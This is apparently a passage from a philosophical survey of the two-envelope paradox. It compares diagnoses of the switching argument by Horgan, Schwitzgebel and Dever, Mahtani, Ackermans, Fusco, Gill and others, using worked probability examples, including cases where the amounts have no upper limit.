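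To deal with both faults, Horgan replaced his appeal to standard distributions with an appeal to the symmetry of the evidence. The two states "O contains x/2" and "O contains 2x" hold the amount in M fixed and let the amount in O vary. In the original problem, you have no information that justifies treating the envelopes differently, so the calculation introduces an asymmetry that isn't in your evidence. If z is the smaller amount, the sums z and 2z stay fixed and only swap places between the two states, which fits the evidence. In the coin-flip case, you know that M came first and O was derived from it. Holding M fixed reflects this difference between the envelopes, while the symmetrical calculation ignores it.

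Horgan calls a set of states *symmetry and asymmetry reflecting* if any symmetry or asymmetry in what it holds fixed and what it lets vary corresponds to one in your total information. His first replacement principle requires you to maximise a nonstandard expected utility if its states have this feature and it gives a ratio-scale ordering that you can determine. This also avoids the problem with infinite averages, since you don't have to survey any distributions.

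Horgan offers this condition only as a sufficient one, because two further examples show that it is too narrow. In one, someone puts a whole number of dollars, at least 2, into one envelope and the square of that number into another. You should obviously take the square. But the square is twice the first amount if that amount is 2, and ten times the first amount if it is 10, so you can rank the two acts but can't determine the ratio of their values.

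In the other example, the first envelope has two compartments, holding unknown amounts x and y. One fair coin decides whether the second envelope's first compartment holds x/2 or 2x, and another decides whether its second compartment holds y/4 or 4y. The first envelope is worth x + y, and the second is worth (5/4)x + (17/8)y in expectation. The second is better for any positive x and y, but the calculation needs more than one unit.

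Horgan's final principle allows for both examples. A nonstandard expected utility uses one or more noncanonical terms for amounts. The principle says that rationality requires you to maximise it if and only if its states are symmetry and asymmetry reflecting and it ranks the acts in an order that you can determine. The second condition is needed because you can know how the amounts are related without knowing which is larger. For example, if one envelope holds a multiple of 3 and the other holds the square of a third of that amount, the second envelope is worse when the first holds 3 (1 against 3), equal when it holds 9, and better when it holds 12 (16 against 12).

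### Explanation or sorting

The principle of 2000 permits a nonstandard calculation when it agrees with the standard ones, but doesn't explain why a calculation in one unit agrees and a calculation in another doesn't. The revised principle explains why the result in the original problem can't be trusted, since holding M fixed favours one of two envelopes about which you know the same things. It doesn't explain where the extra quarter comes from, or why a calculation that treats the envelopes differently should favour the one it lets vary.

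Ackermans gives a more direct explanation when x is read as a fixed unknown amount. The two-state model leaves out your uncertainty about x, and that uncertainty affects the comparison because what you can expect to gain or lose by switching depends on how much you hold. He is therefore not surprised that a model with M fixed and one with O fixed give opposite advice. This is consistent with Horgan's view that the probabilities are correct.

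Horgan concedes that his key notion is vague. He says one can often tell by inspection whether a set of states reflects the evidence, and he leaves sharpening the notion for later. His 2017 collection reprints an abridged version of the paper.

Inspection is less reliable when the coin is not fair. Suppose someone puts $2 or $8 into M with equal probability, then tosses a coin to decide whether O gets double or half that amount. The coin's bias depends on M, with a 9/10 chance of doubling if M holds $2 and a 9/10 chance of halving if M holds $8. Overall, O is still equally likely to be double M or half of it, and M was still filled first, so holding M fixed seems to reflect what you know. Switching then has an expected value of 1.25 in units of M, compared with 1 for sticking, but in dollars its expected value is only $4.45, compared with $5 for sticking.

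Horgan could answer that your evidence contains another asymmetry, between small and large amounts in M, which the two states fail to reflect. That is fair, but his definition doesn't say which asymmetries count, and we find this one by noticing that the chance of doubling depends on the amount in M. With a fair coin, the chance doesn't depend on that amount, so the 1.25 calculation gives the right ratio.

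## Rival explanations of the error

With the biased coin, the calculation in units of M fails because M is usually small when the coin doubles it and usually large when the coin halves it. M averages $2.60 before a doubling and $7.40 before a halving. Schwitzgebel and Dever test any unit of calculation by checking for this kind of difference. They answer Horgan by name only in a note, where they cite his 2000 paper and say his constraint resembles theirs but is "vague and difficult to interpret". The complaint fits his 2001 principle better, since he concedes that its key notion is vague.

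### Units with a constant average

Schwitzgebel and Dever divide the possible states into events, which here are "O is double M" and "O is half of M". They allow a calculation with a variable x if x has the same average in every event and, within each event, every payoff is a linear function of x (a fixed multiple of x plus a fixed sum).

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Switching brings you 2x in one event and x/2 in the other, so you have to double the average of x from one event and halve the average of x from the other. You can combine the results into 1.25x only if the two averages are the same number. Here are the averages for four units, in the 1-2-4-8 example and in the coin-flip case with M equally likely to be 2 or 4:

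| Unit | 1-2-4-8, O double | 1-2-4-8, O half | Coin flip, O double | Coin flip, O half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7/3 | 14/3 | 3 | 3 |
| O | 14/3 | 7/3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| The smaller amount | 7/3 | 7/3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The total, M + O | 7 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 |

The smaller amount and the total pass this test in the 1-2-4-8 example, and only M passes it in the coin-flip case. Horgan's principles lead to the same results, but the test also explains why M is misleading in the first case but not the second.

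The mistake can occur with a single envelope. In one of Schwitzgebel and Dever's examples, an envelope holds $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal probability, and you may take $3.50 instead of opening it. If you open it, you get double the contents if they are $1 or $2, and just the contents if they are $3 or $4. Calling the contents x, you might value opening at 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × x = 1.5x, which is $3.75 because x averages $2.50. But the four possible payoffs are $2, $4, $3 and $4, which average $3.25, so you should take the $3.50. The first calculation overlooks that the contents average $1.50 when you get double and $3.50 when you don't. Because there is only one envelope, Horgan's appeal to symmetry between envelopes hardly applies.

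Another of their examples shows why the payoffs must be linear. An envelope gets $10 if a coin lands heads, and $0 or $20 with equal probability if it lands tails, so the contents average $10 either way. One bet pays the contents after heads and their square after tails, and a second bet pays the square after heads and the contents after tails. Calculating with x = 10 gives $55 for both, but the first bet is really worth $105, because the square of the contents averages 200 after tails, not 100.

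Mahtani argues for a similar restriction on decision tables in *The Objects of Credence* (2024). Under her rule, which she calls sameness of expectation of value, a term for an outcome is acceptable only if you expect what it refers to to have the same value under each event. Fusco describes this as a refinement of Horgan's strategy of stating outcomes in epistemically rigid terms, which pick out the same thing in every state the chooser considers possible. Mahtani's rule is more lenient, since the total in the envelopes can be 3, 6 or 12 as long as it averages 7 under both events.

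Ackermans has two objections to her rule. The first is that its result depends on how you group the states into events in the table. If you put all six states into a single event, M trivially has the same average in every event, and the rule lets you compare 1 with 1.25. Schwitzgebel and Dever escape this objection because O is not a linear function of M over all six states. The second objection is that if the amounts have no upper limit, M can have an infinite average in both events, so the rule permits the bad argument.

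Ackermans's own condition, *ratio commensurability*, closes both gaps. For a unit Z, it requires that the states can be divided into events within which M/Z and O/Z are each constant, and that Z has the same finite, non-zero average z in every event. If M is *a* times Z throughout an event, then M averages *a* × z in that event. Weighting these averages by the probabilities of the events and adding them up shows that the expected value of M is z times the expected value of M/Z. The same holds for O with the same z. Since amounts of money are positive, z is positive, so comparing the expected ratios gives the same ranking as comparing the expected dollars. When the unit is the total, z is 7 and both ratios average 1/2, so each envelope has an expected value of $3.50.

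These conditions do not require you to know the probabilities of the various amounts. Because you chose blindly, the smaller amount has the same average whether or not you hold it, and that is enough if the average is finite. Horgan can still point to cases that the conditions leave out. In his example of a number and its square, the square isn't a linear function of the first amount, but this is harmless because the square is larger in every state and you need no calculation. In his example of the reliable source, there are no averages to compare, but this matters only if the example is coherent.

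### Whether x must refer to a fixed amount

The conditions on averages let x vary from state to state. But Katz and Olin (2007), in *A Tale of Two Envelopes*, think comparisons of utility across states make sense only if x is rigid. They distinguish two formulations of the switching argument and find in each a mistake that arises before any question of probability.

In one formulation, they blame the conditionals the argument uses to fill in the payoffs, such as "if O is the larger amount, switching gets me 2x". Such a conditional could go wrong. Suppose the envelopes hold $2 and $4 and yours holds the $4. If x is 4, the conditional gives a payoff of $8, but neither envelope holds $8. Had you picked the smaller amount, you would have had $2 and O would have been $4.

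In the other formulation, Katz and Olin object that the two states don't exhaust the possibilities, because M contains x in both, yet for all you know O contains x. Horgan has a good answer. If M holds 16, you can't rule out that O holds 16, but you can rule out that O holds the actual quantity in M, because you know the amounts differ. So the two states exhaust the possibilities if x is short for "the actual quantity in M", but not if x is a name for 16. Horgan's claim that probability is intensional predicts this difference.

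Langtry's *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox* (2004) offers better evidence that the error arises before probabilities are introduced. Langtry's chooser has no probabilities and follows the maximin rule, picking the act whose worst outcome is best. If x is the amount in M, sticking gets you x and switching might get you only x/2, so you should stick. If y is the amount in O, you should switch by the same rule. Conditions on averages can't explain this conflict, since the argument uses no averages. Horgan's revised principle does better if extended from expected utilities to tables of payoffs, because each table holds one envelope fixed and lets the other vary. In the 1-2-4-8 example, the worst outcome of either act is $1, so the full table gives a tie.

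Langtry also denies that sticking could have an expected value of x when x is a definite but unknown sum. If you buy a lottery ticket without any idea of the prize, and the prize turns out to be $10,000, it doesn't follow that your ticket had 100 times the expected value of one with a $100 prize. An expected value is supposed to help you choose, so you must be able to identify it from what you know. This objection counts against Horgan's label "nonstandard expected utility" more than against his advice, since he agrees that such a figure often shouldn't guide you.

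De Canson replies explicitly to Horgan, and to Katz and Olin, that a term can shift its reference harmlessly. An example from Schwitzgebel and Dever supports her. You may keep the contents of an envelope or stake them on a double-or-half coin toss. The envelope will contain an odd number of cents if you decline the bet and an even number if you accept, but the expected amount in it is the same either way. If x is the amount in the envelope, there is no fact about which sum x refers to before you decide, but it is still right to compare 1.25x for betting with x for keeping the money.

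De Canson's own diagnosis is that the argument swaps one decision problem for another. She lists three assumptions of the original puzzle:

1. Any amount that might be in M might also be in O, and the other way round.
2. One envelope always holds twice as much as the other.
3. Each envelope is equally likely to hold more.

The two-state table violates the first assumption, because your envelope (M) holds x in both states and the other envelope (O) holds x in neither. The table therefore describes the coin-flip case, in which switching is rational. The words "let x be the amount in your envelope" in line 1 replace the original problem with that case.

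This explains well why the argument is tempting, since every line of it would be correct in a very similar problem. But her assumptions are too weak to guarantee that M and O are worth the same. Suppose that (2, 1) and (2, 4) each have a probability of 0.4, and (1, 2) and (4, 2) each have a probability of 0.1, with M given first. All three assumptions hold, but M is worth $2.10 and O is worth $2.40. This case differs from the original puzzle, where every pair of amounts is as likely in one order as in the other. Her first assumption should require the two orders to be equally probable, not just possible.

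Fusco keeps terms like "the amount I actually have" but changes how they enter the calculation. She borrows a method from Robert Stalnaker, who noticed that the truth of a sentence can depend on the world in two ways. In Fusco's example, she points at a picture of the actor Alec Baldwin playing Donald Trump and says "He makes me smile". The facts determine both who "he" is and whether that man makes her smile. *Diagonalisation* uses each possible world in both ways, by asking what the sentence would mean if that world were the real one and whether it would be true there. Fusco applies this to value as well as to truth. "The amount I actually have" is worth x if you have the lesser envelope, with x in it, and 2x if you have the greater one. Sticking and switching then both have an expected value of 1.5x.

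The answer is right, but x now stands for the smaller amount, which is also unknown. Diagonalisation shows why M shouldn't count as one fixed sum across the two states, but not why the smaller amount may serve as the unit. For that, Fusco still needs something like Schwitzgebel and Dever's condition.

Fusco also criticizes Horgan by name, arguing that a ban on terms that aren't epistemically rigid would be too strict. Sleeping Beauty doesn't know which day "today" refers to, but she can hardly think about her situation without the word. This would be a serious objection to a general ban, but Horgan's later principle doesn't impose one. It permits noncanonical terms for payoffs when they reflect the evidence, and "today" in Beauty's case isn't a term for a payoff. Cassell's *Review of The Objects of Credence* (2025) is another recent response to Mahtani's book, which Ackermans credits with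 reviving the debate.

### Whether the puzzle needs philosophy of language

In *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, the statistician Gill (2020) thinks the switching argument is simply a mistaken calculation of the kind that probability theory is meant to prevent. He thinks philosophers who work on it without knowing elementary probability are mostly wasting their time, and that "at best they will reinvent the wheel".

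Gill says that we can't tell what the argument is meant to calculate. If it is the overall average of O, the probabilities of one half are correct, but 2M and M/2 should be replaced by the average of O in each event. If it is the average of O given a particular amount in M, 2M and M/2 are correct, but the probabilities needn't be one half. Horgan differs from Jackson, Menzies and Oppy over these two readings of line 3.

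Gill proves that both readings run into the same obstacle. Take any two unequal amounts whose probabilities stay the same when you swap the envelopes. When M is the larger, it averages more than O does. By symmetry, O's average when it is the smaller equals M's average when M is the smaller. So M averages more when it is the larger than when it is the smaller, which means that the size of M is not independent of whether you hold the larger amount. Independence works in both directions, so for some amounts the probability that you hold the larger can't be one half. (If the averages are infinite, Gill first replaces the amounts with scores that keep their order but have an upper limit, and the proof then works as before.)

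Ackermans takes a position between Gill and the philosophers. Ackermans holds that formal probability gives clearer diagnoses and that the philosophy of language is at most marginally relevant, but that the philosophers found a real problem in a form of reasoning that works in some cases and not in others. Ackermans also takes seriously the two-state model behind Horgan's preferred construal, the fifth of five, but calls it an impoverished sample space because it leaves out the chooser's uncertainty about x.

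Leaving out details is often harmless, because an omission matters only if it affects the decision. If you want to know whether the President of the European Commission is a woman, you can work with two possibilities, "she is" and "she isn't", even if you don't know who the President is. Ackermans gives a sufficient condition for a safe omission: when you fix some quantity at one of its possible values, the payoffs stay in proportion to their averages in the full table. In the 1-2-4-8 example, M averages 7/3 when it is the smaller amount and 14/3 when it is the larger. If you hold the total at 6, M is 2 or 4, which is 6/7 of each average, and the same goes for O, so the small model is a scaled-down copy of the full one. If you hold M at 4, it is 4 in both states, and no single factor turns 7/3 and 14/3 into 4 and 4.

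Ackermans accepts the probabilities in this model and needs Horgan's main claim, or Mahtani's version of it, to defend them against the charge of irrationality. If M holds 4 and x were just another name for 4, the model would make you certain that M is 4, which you have no reason to believe. So philosophy of language helps state the argument in this form, but a statistician can identify the fault, a mismatch of averages, without mentioning reference.

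### Amounts without an upper limit

All these explanations rely on a loss that balances the gains. In the 1-2-4-8 example, that loss is $4 when M is 8, and a longer series has a similar loss at its upper end. A series with no largest amount has no such loss.

The pairs can't then all be equally likely, but they don't have to be. The coin that lands tails with probability 2/3 again provides an example. If the first heads comes on toss n, one envelope gets $2ⁿ and the other gets twice as much, and you choose one at random. If M is 2, O must be 4. If M is 4, either the first heads came on toss 2 and you have the smaller amount, or it came on toss 1 and you have the larger. Those cases have probabilities of 1/9 and 1/6, so O is 8 with probability 2/5 and 2 with probability 3/5, and its expected value is 4.40. The same odds apply to every larger M, so whenever M is at least 4, the expected value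 of O is 2/5 × 2M + 3/5 × M/2, or 1.1 times M.

You would want to switch if you saw the amount in your envelope, whatever it was. It seems to follow that you should switch without looking, but the same reasoning about the other envelope implies that you should stick. Horgan's diagnosis doesn't apply to this argument, because the payoffs are in dollars and the probabilities are correct for each amount. His symmetry principle, with the smaller amount as the unit, still implies that you should be indifferent, but it doesn't identify a false step in the argument.

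Such a case can arise only if the expected amount in each envelope is infinite. With finite averages, a gain for every value of M would make O worth more than M overall, which is impossible when the envelopes are symmetrical. With infinite averages, both are infinite and neither is greater. David Chalmers argues in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* that any particular sum is disappointing when the expected value was infinite, so you would always like another try once you have looked, but that is no reason to switch beforehand. This solution requires giving up the plausible rule that an act is better if it has the higher expected utility given each possible value of some unknown.

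Gill goes further in thinking that expected values can be a bad guide even with a very high upper limit on the amounts, since nearly every draw will fall far below the average. That may be a reason not to pay the average amount for an envelope, but it doesn't explain the error in the switching argument. With any upper limit, the full calculation correctly gives keeping and switching the same expected value.

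Clark and Shackel found a case that is harder to dismiss, in which the expected amount in each envelope is infinite but the average gain from switching is finite. That average depends on how you group the outcomes. It is a gain of 7/12 of a pound if you group them by the amount in M, a loss of 7/12 of a pound if you group them by the amount in O, and zero if you group them by the total. They argue that only zero is correct, because grouping by the total pairs each possible gain with the equally likely loss at every stage of the sum.

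Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2003 that the expected value of O − M is undefined here, so standard decision theory doesn't rank the two acts, and that averaging expectations goes beyond that theory. They added that the appeal to symmetry would convince only people who already accepted the conclusion. Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answer that averaging conditional expectations is routine and that calling the value undefined abandons the problem. They compare a variant in which someone fills M first and then makes O half or double M, with odds that depend on M. In that case, they say you should group by M and switch, because the calculation has to follow how the amounts came about.

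That comparison weakens their case. Their variant gives every pair of amounts the same probability as the original does, so it is just as symmetrical and differs only in which envelope is filled first. One can fill the envelopes in the 1-2-4-8 example this way too, by drawing M first and then O with matching odds. This produces the same six states with the same probabilities, and nobody would gain by switching.
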